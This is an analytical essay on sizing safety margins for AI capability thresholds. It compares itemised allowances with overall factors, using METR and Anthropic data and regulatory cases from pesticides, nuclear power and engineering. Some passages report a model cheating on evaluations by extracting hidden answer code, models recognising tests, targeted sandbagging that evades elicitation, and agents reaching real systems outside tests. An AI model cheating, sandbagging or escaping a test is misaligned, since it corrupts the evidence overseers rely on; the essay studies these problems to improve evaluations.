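Measurement error is the simplest allowance to calculate, but the data suggest that developers could easily make it too small. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model as reaching the warning level if it passed at least three of five tasks. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman's post about the policy that replaced it, argued that such a small sample could easily mislead. A model with a true success rate of 55% on tasks of this kind has a 41% chance of passing two or fewer of the five, and so missing the warning level. With 50 tasks, the chance that it falls below half is about 20%, and with 500 it is about 1%. A developer can therefore shrink this allowance by paying for more tasks.

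Real tests have wider errors than the invented example assumes. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range is about 2.2 times the estimate. Replacing the example's 1.3 for measurement error with 2.2 would raise the combined factor from 7.8 to about 13, and the developer would no longer clear the model.

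To estimate the margin for elicitation, testers have to keep improving a model and record the gains. METR did this in 2024 with 195 tasks in areas such as programming, system administration and research questions. GPT-4 completed 5% of them before OpenAI's post-training and 30% after it. METR then added better prompts and tools, and had the model generate eight possible actions at each step, from which a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best. These additions raised the score to 38%, but the gain over 30% was not statistically significant.

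The two gains would lead to very different allowances. Testers can miss most of what a raw model can do, but may miss much less with a well-trained one. The figures also don't translate directly into a multiplier. Going from 30% to 38% multiplies the tasks completed by 1.27, or the odds of success by 1.43, but neither number measures how much longer the model's tasks could be. Each score has an error of 6 points either way. If those errors were independent, the gain of 8 points could be anything from about zero to 16.

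METR gave reasons why its estimates could be wrong in either direction. It chose tasks partly because they would separate agents at this level, which may exaggerate the gains. It spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so the 5% may be too low. But it may also have understated the gains, because it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, left out many obvious techniques, and included few tasks that concerned dangerous skills, on which developers may have done less tuning. It expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

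McFadyen and colleagues' newer results varied so much from test to test that a developer would need a separate elicitation allowance for each kind of capability. The developer would also have to measure each allowance again as models change.

As with METR's one-hour bound, this precision matters less when a model is far from the threshold. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee conceded that testers had significantly under-elicited the company's models, but said the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to make them cross.

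Growth is harder to size, and Anthropic's attempt shows how one soft number can affect a whole product. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018:

*4.2 (more computation) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35*

Anthropic cited published research for the first two figures, while the third is the informal estimate mentioned earlier. It used the result, 35, to set its threshold for the speed of AI progress. It chose two years' growth within one year, so it squared 35 and rounded to about 1,000. Squaring 35 also squares any error in it. If post-training contributes a factor of 2 a year, the threshold would be about 550, and if it contributes a factor of 4, about 2,200. Anthropic repeated the figures unchanged in March 2025.

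Stein-Perlman thought the 3 might be too high. He also pointed out that nobody can observe effective compute directly, so testers have to infer it from noisy benchmarks. If computation keeps growing at its usual rate, he calculated, all the extra progress has to come from the other two sources, which would have to advance 2.7 times as fast, not just twice as fast. He could work this out because Anthropic had published the parts as well as the total of 1,000. The split let a critic find the weakest number and see what followed from the rest, but it didn't make the 3 any more accurate.

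Sometimes the score itself is too uncertain for any list of allowances to help. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on its tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
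|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Multiplying 11.3 hours by the example's 7.8 gives 88 hours, and the panel's factor of 10 gives 113, so neither margin would cover the effect of this one scoring decision. The right scoring decision may also depend on the danger being assessed. Breaking into a test's hidden files demonstrates some of the skill a model would need for a cyberattack, but not the ability to do the research task it bypassed.

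METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It turned to other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from this evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. But METR had not measured the model's distance from the threshold, so a developer would have had no figure to which it could apply an itemised or an overall margin.

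## Do named allowances get bargained down?

An allowance protects nobody if the developer lowers it as soon as it blocks a release. Critics of itemised margins can argue that a list encourages this. Each allowance has its own evidence and specialists, and someone can usually make a plausible case for lowering it a little, but nobody has the job of defending the total. Supporters can reply that people who want a release will try to lower any margin, and that a list at least lets others see which allowances they tried to lower.

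There is little direct evidence from AI, because no developer has published a full list of allowances with a size for each. American regulators of pesticides and nuclear reactors have used named allowances for decades, and their records show which ones were reduced, on what grounds, and whether any were later raised again.

### Four small cuts

Suppose the developer in the invented example wants to release a model that scores 9 hours. The combined factor of 7.8 raises this to 70 hours, far above the 40-hour threshold. The testers point out that they now give the model more time on each task. The product team notes that the test already includes most of the tools customers use. The training team offers to hold the next assessment a little sooner, and a statistician has added some tasks. Each asks for a cut of 15% in one allowance and gets it:

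| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Post-release enhancement | 2 | 1.7 |
| Growth between assessments | 2 | 1.7 |
| Measurement error | 1.3 | 1.11 |
| Combined factor | 7.8 | 4.1 |
| Highest score that clears the threshold | 5.1 hours | 9.8 hours |

The model now passes, at about 37 hours. The combined factor has fallen by 48%, although nobody asked for more than 15%.

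Each cut is hard to refuse on its own. If an allowance is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, as assumed in the previous section, nobody can show that 2 is right and 1.7 is wrong. But the risk grows with each cut. If the original four figures were honest best guesses with independent errors, a model at the old limit of 5.1 hours had a 50% chance of being above the threshold. A model at the new limit has a 58% chance after one cut and a 79% chance after all four.

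A panel with a single factor of 10 would have to lower it to 4.1 to clear the same range of scores. Someone would have to propose that 59% cut openly, which is a good argument for an overall margin. But the panel could also cut the factor by 15% at each of four successive releases, leaving it at 5.2 without ever approving a large cut. The danger comes from judging small cuts separately, which people can do across releases as easily as across a list of allowances, unless a rule sets a minimum for the total margin.

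A smaller allowance is not always worse. If the developer actually tests sooner, the model's capabilities will grow less between tests. Distinguishing bargaining from learning requires asking what people knew after the cut that they had not known before it.

### A tenfold factor for children

For pesticides, US regulators usually apply two safety factors of 10 that are customary in toxicology, one for the difference between animals and people and one for differences among people. In 1996 Congress added a third factor of 10 to protect infants and children. *Two Decades of Enhancing Children’s Environmental Health Protection* describes the law as a compromise between public concern for children and industry's dislike of an inflexible older rule. *Benefits and Risks of Pesticide Testing on Humans* (Needleman, Reigart and colleagues, 2005) notes that both houses passed it unanimously, with support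 from pesticide manufacturers, paediatricians and environmentalists.

The new factor covers harm before and after birth, and gaps in the data. The EPA may use a different figure only if reliable data show that it will be safe for infants and children, so the law puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a smaller allowance. The EPA's early guidance went further and favoured applying the factor when the science was in doubt, according to *Pesticides and environmental injustice in the USA*.

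The EPA has nevertheless reduced or dropped the factor for most pesticides. *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020) gives the fullest record. Naidenko works for the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation. She examined 59 assessments from 2011 to 2019 and collected earlier counts by Consumers Union, the National Research Council and the Government Accountability Office. She treated organophosphates, insecticides that attack the nervous system, separately.

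| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers Union, 2001 | 82 decisions on organophosphates | Tenfold factor in 13 (16%) |
| National Research Council, 2006 | 59 pesticides | Some extra factor for 11, tenfold for 5 of them |
| Government Accountability Office, 2013 | Decisions from 1996 to 2012 | Tenfold factor in 22% |
| Naidenko, 2020 | 41 other pesticides, long-term exposure through food | Tenfold for 3, threefold for 2, none for 36 |
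| Naidenko, 2020 | 12 organophosphates, from 2015 | Tenfold for 11, none for 1 |

The EPA seldom applied the full factor even in the first years, so these counts don't show that people gradually wore it down. Nor do they prove that the EPA lowered it under pressure. If Congress chose 10 because it would be more than enough for nine pesticides in ten, good data would justify lowering it nine times in ten. A defender of the EPA can add that the two older factors still give a hundredfold margin. When the EPA did keep an extra factor for pesticides other than organophosphates, the main reason was a gap or weakness in the data, such as a missing study, which is consistent with an allowance that shrinks as knowledge improves.

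But the EPA also had reasons to hurry. Its inspector general wrote in 2006 that the agency had mainly measured its success under the law by whether it kept to its schedule for reviewing pesticides, rather than by whether it reduced risks to children. Individual cases are more informative than the totals. For example, EPA scientists recommended a factor of 10 for the fungicide tebuconazole in 1998. Ten years later the agency set it at 3, citing an unpublished analysis of the toxicity studies. A new measurement or calculation may well have justified the lower factor, but outsiders could not readily check it.

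By contrast, regulators seem to have kept the two older factors unchanged out of custom, neither cutting them nor making increases that the evidence might support. Naidenko cites research suggesting that people's sensitivity can vary more than tenfold, yet regulators have kept using 10 by default.

### One insecticide, three decisions

Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, was the exception among the 12 organophosphates. In 2016 the EPA applied the extra tenfold factor for protecting children. In 2017 it rejected a petition to ban chlorpyrifos residues on food and reduced the factor to 1, which removed the extra protection.

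The EPA relied on a study comparing young and adult rats from Dow AgroSciences, a manufacturer of chlorpyrifos. Chlorpyrifos blocks an enzyme that nerves need. Repeated daily doses of 0.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight reduced the enzyme's activity by 10% in female pups, while adults needed 1.0 milligram for the same effect, so the pups were only about 1.25 times as sensitive. The EPA considered the study high-quality and well designed. Naidenko objects that the study was neither published nor peer-reviewed, and that the decision contradicted the agency's own conclusion about organophosphates as a group.

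The new measurement did not address the main reason for the allowance. The EPA had kept the tenfold factor for organophosphates because of uncertainty about harm to the developing brain, but the study measured an enzyme. An AI developer could make the same mistake by lowering its elicitation allowance for cyberattacks after a study of mathematics problems.

The allowance later went back up. In *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ordered the EPA either to change the permitted residues and find them safe, or to revoke them. The EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocations* (2021) revoked them all. The EPA (2022) explained that it had returned to the default factor of 10 because of uncertainty about effects on the developing nervous system of fetuses, infants and children. In 2023, another federal appeals court found the total ban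 was an error. Judge Stras wrote that the agency could have kept the uses that satisfied the statutory safety margin. A legal commentary on JD Supra notes that some uses met the standard even with the extra tenfold factor, so the dispute by then was about how far the ban should go.

Critics could attack the cut because the EPA had to state the factor and its reason. But the petitioners needed 14 years from their first request for a ban in 2007 to succeed, and they needed a law that courts could enforce. Nobody outside an AI company can take it to court for lowering a voluntary allowance from 2 to 1.7.

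The EPA raised the allowance in other cases too. In the early years it applied the tenfold factor to only a minority of organophosphates, but after a 2015 review of research on brain development, it decided to keep the factor for the whole group. For inhalation of two of them, bensulide and phosmet, it raised the factor to 30 because necessary inhalation studies were also missing.

Pressure can also shift from the allowances to the number they multiply. The EPA gave the herbicide metolachlor a children's factor of 1 in both 2018 and 2019, so that factor could hardly go lower. But in 2019 it proposed starting from an older rat study, where the harmless dose was 26 milligrams, instead of a dog study, where it was 9.7. This would raise the exposure limit 2.7-fold without changing any allowance. For an AI model, the scoring decision that moved METR's estimate from 11 hours to over 270 would allow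 a far larger change than any item on the list.

### Two per cent of reactor power

Operators of nuclear reactors have to calculate whether the emergency cooling system could keep the fuel cool enough if a pipe broke and the normal coolant escaped. From 1974, the method most of them used required them to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power before the break. The extra 2% was "to allow for such uncertainties as instrumentation error".

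Operators calculate a reactor's power from the heat it gives to the water flowing through the steam system, so an error in measuring the flow causes an error in the calculated power. By the late 1990s, manufacturers were offering meters that measured flow by timing pulses of sound through the water, which they said was more accurate. An operator that could measure power to within 0.4% could raise output by 1.6% and still stay within the 102% it had analysed. Engineers call this measurement uncertainty recapture.

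The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) reported that the records appeared to contain no basis for the 2%. A 1973 staff proposal had mentioned only instrumentation error. Somebody later added the words "such as", which suggested that the 2% might also cover other things, as a residual allowance would. The NRC could not establish when or why the words were added. It concluded that the 2% had been for measurement error alone, and let operators justify a smaller figure. Once the people who set an allowance have left and their reasons are forgotten, whatever it covered besides the measurable part is easy to lose.

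The NRC had asked the public whether the 2% covered anything else. It received comments from four utilities, the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, and Caldon, which made one of the new meters. All supported the change, and neither the institute nor Caldon named another source of error. Caldon also proposed criteria for approving smaller allowances, which the NRC thought appeared to be based on the use of Caldon's own meter. The NRC found them helpful but declined to make them official.

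The NRC reasoned partly that other assumptions in the calculation were far more cautious. For instance, operators had to add 20% to the standard figure for the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown. Experiments suggested that the method overestimated the fuel's peak temperature by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit, while 1% more power changed it by only about 15 degrees. This was a sensible argument for one small cut, but the overall margin can be lost if people argue for cutting each allowance by pointing to the caution in the others.

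The institute suggested that operators whose measurement error turned out to exceed 2% could make up for it with spare caution elsewhere in the calculation. The NRC refused to let them apply the rules in this "piecemeal" way. Those operators could either correct the problem, for example by running at lower power, or switch to a realistic analysis that accounts for all the uncertainties together.

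Operators had a reason to buy better meters because they could then sell more electricity, and the NRC had a reason to accept a smaller allowance because the meters were more accurate. Travers (2000), in *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K*, told the commissioners that the change would "facilitate small but cost-beneficial power uprates". The NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists more than 70 such uprates between 1999 and 2021, most of them between 1.4% and 1.7%. Ten more should follow by 2030, according to the NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates*.

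Then one of the new meters proved unreliable. Exelon had installed it at its Byron and Braidwood plants starting in 1999, and noticed that Byron produced more power than Braidwood, although the reactors were identical. Crane (2004), in *INPO Classifies Overpower Condition as Significant*, told Exelon's staff that the meter had given false readings and that all four reactors had run above their licensed power, the worst reaching 102.6%. According to Crane, none had exceeded the criteria of its safety analysis.

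Exelon had not used the meter to claim a smaller allowance. The NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) distinguishes plants that wanted a power increase from those, like Byron and Braidwood, that used the meter to recover output lost when older equipment degraded. NRC staff had not specifically reviewed the second use. But the error was larger than the full 2% allowance, and an operator that had already given up 1.6 points of it to raise output would have had only 0.4 left.

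The NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007), a staff note, reports that this type of meter had led six plants to exceed their licensed power, and acknowledges that the safety evaluations of 2000 had not dealt adequately with how water flows through the pipes. The NRC (2007) suspended its approval of the meter for power increases, but told the public in a notice that the plants had operated safely. In January 2004, the NRC had approved an increase from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska. It reversed this in May at the operator's request, before the operator had used the extra power, because the meter was not accurate enough. The NRC could restore the allowance there because the cut had rested on one named instrument. If a panel had taken the same 1.6% off a general margin because measurement had improved, it would have been harder to know what to restore when the meter proved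 inaccurate.

### A safety factor of three

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 gives reason to doubt that one overall margin is harder to bargain down than four separate allowances, as its defenders may hope. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, and the shuttle broke up with seven people on board. On earlier flights, gas had already eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed these joints.

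The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, found that the criteria for approving flights often became gradually less strict. On a flight a year before the disaster, an O-ring had eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials concluded that there was "a safety factor of three".

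Feynman called this a strange use of the term. A bridge with a safety factor of three should carry three times its expected load without cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, there is no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The O-rings were not designed to erode, and nobody understood the erosion well enough to know that it would stop at a third next time.

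The officials treated the distance that happened to remain as if somebody had required it. They never had to lower a requirement, because they calculated their safety factor from the damage itself. If the gas had gone halfway into the ring, the same reasoning would have produced a safety factor of two. A panel that calls a model "comfortably below the threshold" can make the same mistake. If it has never written down how much room it needs, it can call a gap of 10 comfortable this year and a gap of 5 comfortable the next.

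A list might have helped at NASA, because an allowance for variation between flights would have made somebody state how much deeper the next erosion could go. But officials could have based that allowance on the flights that had ended well. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's staff and contractors reviewed each sign of damage, judged it an acceptable risk, and started the next review from that judgment. In her account, they did not knowingly break their rules to keep to the schedule, but pressure of time and money shaped what seemed normal to them. If Vaughan is right, writing everything down is not enough, because NASA's reviews produced plenty of documents.

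Challenger is also an imperfect test of overall margins. The factor of three concerned one part of the rocket, and no panel had set it in advance as the margin the whole system needed. The case shows that people can talk themselves into accepting a single figure, but not how often they do.

### Pressure on AI developers

AI companies have acknowledged that competition affects how much caution they can promise. Anthropic writes in its July 2026 policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. For this reason, it will not commit unconditionally to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong case for their own safety. It says it may also pause in other cases.

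This is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that pressure caused a margin to shrink. Anthropic gave a technical reason for dropping its sixfold buffer in 2024, and cited practical experience for testing every six months instead of every three. Outsiders could notice both changes because the old figures were public.

The closest AI example of trimming a named list concerns security. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers at that level did not depend on theft. It based the change on this reasoning and did not cite a new measurement. Whether readers find the reasoning sound or merely convenient,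 they can see which item was removed and argue about it.

In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research to make clear that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing progress by as much. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue at its old pace. The threshold has no stated margin size, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the revision left more room between the threshold and the danger, less, or the same.

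### Which kind loses more?

Counting known cuts would be unfair to itemised margins. Researchers can find the cuts made by the EPA and the NRC because both agencies had to publish their decisions. When an overall margin shrinks inside a company, researchers have no cut to count unless something goes wrong and a commission investigates. The pesticide and nuclear records do show that named allowances come down, often at the urging of people who profit, and that those people also supply much of the evidence. But the records also include increases and reversals, which are hard to explain if bargaining only lowers allowances. On balance, this evidence favours itemised margins wherever an outsider has the power to contest a cut. The advantage is much smaller inside a company that no outsider can challenge, since staff can approve four weak arguments as easily as one.

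For better evidence, each developer would need to record its required margin before a test, in parts or as a whole, and log the date and reason for every later change. Cutting the margin after a model had failed, with no new data, would count as bargaining. Stating how cautious each figure was meant to be would also help. New evidence should raise a best-guess allowance about as often as it lowers it, so a long run of reductions would be suspicious. Reductions should be expected, however, if the developer deliberately set the allowance high enough to cover 19 cases in 20.

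Researchers could also run an experiment without waiting for the companies. They could give two groups of AI testers the same results, and ask one group for four allowances and the other for a single factor. Both groups would then learn that the model had narrowly failed, and hear the same weak arguments for a smaller margin. Two more groups would do the same task without the arguments, to show how far people revise their figures anyway. Volunteers with nothing at stake may resist the arguments longer than staff facing a launch date, so the difference between the groups would be more informative than the size of any one cut.

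## Does a list hide what is not on it?

People can bargain only over allowances that somebody has written down. If nobody thinks of a source of error, it gets no allowance, and when the allowances are multiplied together, that is the same as giving it an allowance of 1. Critics of itemised margins can add that a list makes such gaps harder to notice, because four named allowances, each with a size and a basis, look like a complete account. Reviewers may then spend their time on whether an allowance of 1.5 should be 1.4 instead of looking for missing ones.

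In the worked example, suppose the developer overlooked one source worth a factor of 1.5, such as many copies of the model working together. The combined factor should have been 11.7 instead of 7.8, which raises the adjusted score from 31.2 hours to 46.8, above the 40-hour threshold. Only models that score below 3.4 hours before adjustment should pass, but the developer would clear any model that scores below 5.1.

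The panel uses a factor of 10 and clears anything below 4 hours, so it makes the same mistake over a narrower range of scores. It does better only because its factor is larger, and a list whose allowances multiplied to 10 would have done equally well. The critics therefore need to show that people who work from a list overlook more than people who don't, or leave less room for what they have overlooked.

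### A car that fails to start

Engineers use fault trees to set out how a system can fail. The tree starts from the failure and branches into its possible causes, usually with a last branch for everything else. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing branches in a tree for a car that fails to start.

One group of mechanics saw a full tree and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each of its seven main branches. Another group saw the same tree without three of those branches. The second group should have assigned all the failures from the missing branches to "other problems". Their estimate for that branch was higher, but by only half as much as it should have been. College students were also insensitive to the omissions.

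Expertise seems to reduce the effect but not remove it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by the missing branches, but still did not fully adjust for them.

If AI testers behave like the mechanics, a residual allowance set by feel will be too small. Suppose the developer in the example suspects that its list is incomplete and adds an allowance of √1.5, or about 1.22, which covers half of the missing factor of 1.5 on a logarithmic scale. The combined factor rises to 9.6 and the result to 38 hours, so the developer still clears a model that should fail. This calculation is only an illustration, because the mechanics were dividing up failures, not sizing multipliers.

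The experiment supports the critics' claim that a short list can mislead people who know the subject. But it compared a short list with a fuller one, and the people with the fuller list did better. That is at least as good a reason to write a longer list as to use no list. The mechanics also received their list from someone else and may have trusted it, whereas a developer writes its own.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the mistake. People may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure what belongs under "other", or they may assume that whoever drew the tree left out nothing important. Each would call for a different remedy. If reviewers don't think of missing causes, they should write down their own before they see the developer's list. If they are unsure what "other" means, the developer should define it. If they trust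 the list too much, the developer should say plainly that it is incomplete.

### Error ranges in physics

Physicists who measure a constant of nature, such as the speed of light, publish a range of error with the result. Part of the range covers statistical error. The rest covers possible faults in the instruments or the method, and physicists have to judge how large these could be. Later, better measurements show whether the range was wide enough.

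In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) found that historical published ranges consistently understated the actual errors. For 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the true values, as later established, fell outside ranges that should have excluded only 2%. In seven smaller sets, the share outside ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

A developer can use these figures to estimate how much its stated uncertainty might need to widen. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that should miss 2% of the time but actually misses 14% is too narrow by a factor of about 1.6. If AI testers are as overconfident as the physicists typically were, the uncertainty factor assumed earlier for each allowance rises from 1.5 to 1.9. With independent errors, the factor for the total rises from 2.25 to 3.6, so the range around 7.8 runs from about 2.2 to 28. AI testers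 may be better or worse than physicists at judging their uncertainty, but they are unlikely to be much better, because physicists had good instruments and a long tradition of reporting error.

The study doesn't show how many misses came from faults nobody had listed and how many from listed faults whose size was underestimated. It is also as much evidence against judgment as against lists, because the judged part of the range was the part physicists could most easily get wrong.

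Fischhoff's *Risk*, a guide written for a committee of the US National Research Council, describes a similar result in engineering. Several internationally known soil experts each made a single overall judgment of how high a test embankment could rise before it failed, and gave a range for the answer. The true height lay outside all of their ranges.

### What brings bridges down

Thorburn and MacArthur thought that gross errors in design or construction endanger the public most, and partial factors do not cover such errors. If they are right, the list of factors omits the main danger.

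*Holistic approach in engineering design* (Björnsson, 2015) reviews surveys of past structural failures. In the best-known survey, Matousek and Schneider (1976) examined 800 failures, nearly all in Europe and half in buildings. Björnsson cites it among results that give considerable support to the view that every structural failure involves human error. A later survey by Eldukair and Ayyub covered 604 American failures between 1975 and 1986. It found technical errors in planning, design, construction or operation in 78% of the failures and management errors in 40%; many involved both.

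Such shares depend heavily on how investigators define a cause. One engineer, for example, attributed a floor's fall to gravity. Some safety researchers also object that blaming "human error" ends an inquiry too early, before investigators have asked what led people to make the mistake.

A survey that sorts failures by physical event gives a different picture. Wardhana and Hadipriono collected 503 American bridge failures from 1989 to 2000:

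| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Water, for example a river washing away the soil under a pier | 53% |
| Collisions with lorries, ships or trains | 12% |
| Other outside events, such as fire, ice and earthquakes | 10% |
| Overload | 9% |
| Faults in design, detailing, construction, maintenance or materials | 13% |
| Other | 4% |

Overload, the event that a load factor most obviously guards against, accounts for fewer than one bridge failure in ten. This is weaker evidence against a list of factors than it may seem, for two reasons. First, if the factors work, few bridges will fail from the causes they cover, so most of the remaining failures will have other causes. Second, the failed bridges whose age was known averaged 53 years old. Most of them must have been designed before partial factors became common, so engineers had probably used a single factor for many of them, and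 that did not prevent the failures caused by rivers either.

The surveys do show that a margin of either kind can be generous and still not protect against what causes the failure. Doubling the strength of a bridge deck doesn't help if the river washes away the foundations. Björnsson therefore wants engineers to keep the codes and add a separate assessment of how each particular bridge could fail. He also wants engineers to have more freedom to solve such problems themselves, which gives some support to the defenders of judgment.

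Listing a hazard does not guarantee protection against it. The European codes list lorries hitting bridge supports, but Björnsson simulated such collisions using Swedish traffic and accident data and found that a concrete column designed to the code's traditional values was not safe enough. A reviewer who checked only for missing entries would not have found this problem.

In some famous cases, somebody already knew about the danger that was missing from the list. Until about the middle of the twentieth century, engineers treated wind as a steady push when they checked suspension bridges, although gales had shaken the deck and chains of the Menai Bridge in Wales in the 1820s. They began to take the shaking seriously only after wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. The designers of London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed under its first crowds in 2000, had not found a 1993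 report of similar swaying on a Japanese bridge.

After each of these failures, engineers extended their checks. They now commonly test long suspension bridges in wind tunnels and fit dampers to long, light footbridges. A written list lets the next designer find such lessons, but somebody first has to look for them, and the lesson of the Menai Bridge went unused for a long time.

### Surprises in AI testing

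AI developers have already met unexpected problems that do not fit easily under the usual allowances for elicitation, enhancement, growth and measurement error. For example, Anthropic found with Mythos 5.2 that a model may recognise when it is being tested. A developer could include this in its elicitation allowance, but if it sized that allowance by retesting older models that did not recognise tests, its data would not cover the problem.

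Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* shows how much can rest on the completeness of a list here. The post, from a research organisation that studies how to use untrusted AI models safely, sets out the argument a developer would need in order to rely on a model's test results. The developer first lists the behaviours that could make the model do worse in a test than in use. It then argues that training has removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely. The post gives three examples:

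- the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging;
- the model avoids harmful tasks even after training meant to make it help with anything;
- the model imitates what a person would do, although it could do better by its own methods.

The argument depends on the claim that the developer has "adequately enumerated" these behaviours. If there is a fourth behaviour, nobody has checked whether training removed it. The third example is easy to overlook because it involves no deception. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the humans might have performed below its ability.

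The post accepts that training need not remove all underperformance if there is a safety margin for imprecise elicitation. But it also explains why a general margin may not cover sandbagging. A developer might have ten dangerous tasks, train the model to do its best on five, and test it on the other five. If the model holds back only on the task that matters most to it, and that task is one of the five it was not trained on, the training will not correct the shortfall, and the average shortfall on the other tasks will not show how large it is. The author did not think that models of the time were capable of such targeted sandbagging, but that judgment has to be reassessed for each new generation of models.

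Cheating is another surprise that a familiar heading can obscure. A developer might classify the disputed scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol as measurement error, but an allowance for measurement error based on the number of tasks in a test doesn't account for cheating.

Surprises of this kind can also defeat several safeguards at once. Fischhoff gives the example of a nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama, where the cables for several safety systems ran close together and a single fire damaged all of the emergency cooling systems. He lists this as a common-mode failure in his table of common omissions in risk analysis. A model that holds back whenever it suspects a test would undermine a safety margin in a similar way, because its results would be too low even with more tasks, better tools and more frequent tests.

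In several incidents in 2026, AI agents being tested reached real computer systems outside the test. Neither the allowances on the developer's list nor an overall factor covers this, because both govern what a developer does with a score, and this harm happened during the test meant to produce one. Developers can guard against it only by isolating and monitoring the test. This is a good reason not to treat any margin, however wide, as a complete safety case.

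### Have judged margins been large enough?

Defenders of itemised margins can reply that a panel has no special knowledge of unknown dangers. A danger that nobody on the panel has thought of can affect the panel's factor only through a general feeling that something may be missing. Doorn and Hansson are right that safety factors can protect against dangers that cannot be given a meaningful probability, but only if the factors are big enough. We have to look at the record of experienced people to tell whether they leave enough room when they judge a margin as a whole.

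Plous reports in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* that, before the Challenger disaster, NASA officially estimated that the space shuttle would fail catastrophically once in 100,000 launches. At that rate, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 missions would have been about 1 in 4,000, but Challenger was lost on the programme's twenty-fifth mission. During the inquiry, Feynman found that working engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100 launches, about 1,000 times the managers' figure. The managers' figure was an estimate of risk, not a safety margin, but anyone who believed it would have seen little need for a margin.

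A respected expert can make this worse. Theodore Cooper, a prominent American engineer, oversaw the design of the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers. Björnsson lists calculation errors, an underestimate of the bridge's own weight, unusually high permitted stresses and too much confidence in Cooper, who rarely visited the site, among the contributing causes. Cooper had earlier been among those who criticised a stricter British rule on wind pressure as an overreaction. The rule was introduced after the Tay Bridge collapsed in a storm, killing everyone on a train.

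Safety factors set by judgement have a good record in ordinary buildings, but engineers arrived at them partly by seeing structures collapse. An engineering magazine listed 502 railway bridge failures between 1879 and 1895, from which a later engineer, Alfred Pugsley, estimated that about one in 20 of the railway bridges then in use had collapsed. Not all of these failures came from a factor that was too small. Even so, later bridges were safer in large part because engineers had learned from so many failures, and nobody would accept that many from dangerous AI capabilities.

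Fischhoff's guide suggests when overall judgment can be trusted. When American weather forecasters say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They make many forecasts, have good statistics on past weather, and soon find out whether it rained. A panel that judges AI models makes only a few decisions a year. It may never learn whether a model it cleared could have caused the feared harm, since the absence of an attack does not prove the model was incapable of one.

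On this evidence, neither method deals well with omissions. A panel might leave more room for them than a list would, but there is little sign that experts do so reliably. A list has one practical advantage, which is that a reviewer can go through it and ask what is missing. Fischhoff recommends checklists for roughly this purpose. They help people use what they know and acknowledge what they leave out, though they do not create knowledge.

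Some ways of building a list also make gaps easier to find. Fischhoff describes diagrams that account for all of a poisonous substance, from where it enters a process to where it ends up. Two researchers who did this for mercury concluded that pollution controls had replaced a few large polluters with many small ones without reducing the total released. An AI developer could list every difference between a test and real use, such as the tools, the time allowed, the number of copies and the people involved, and check which allowance covers each one. It could also ask its experts to argue that their own answers are wrong, which Fischhoff reports is one of the few things known to reduce overconfidence.

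### How to size a residual allowance

To size a residual allowance, a developer can study how far off earlier lists turned out to be, since it doesn't know which sources the allowance covers and so can't study those.

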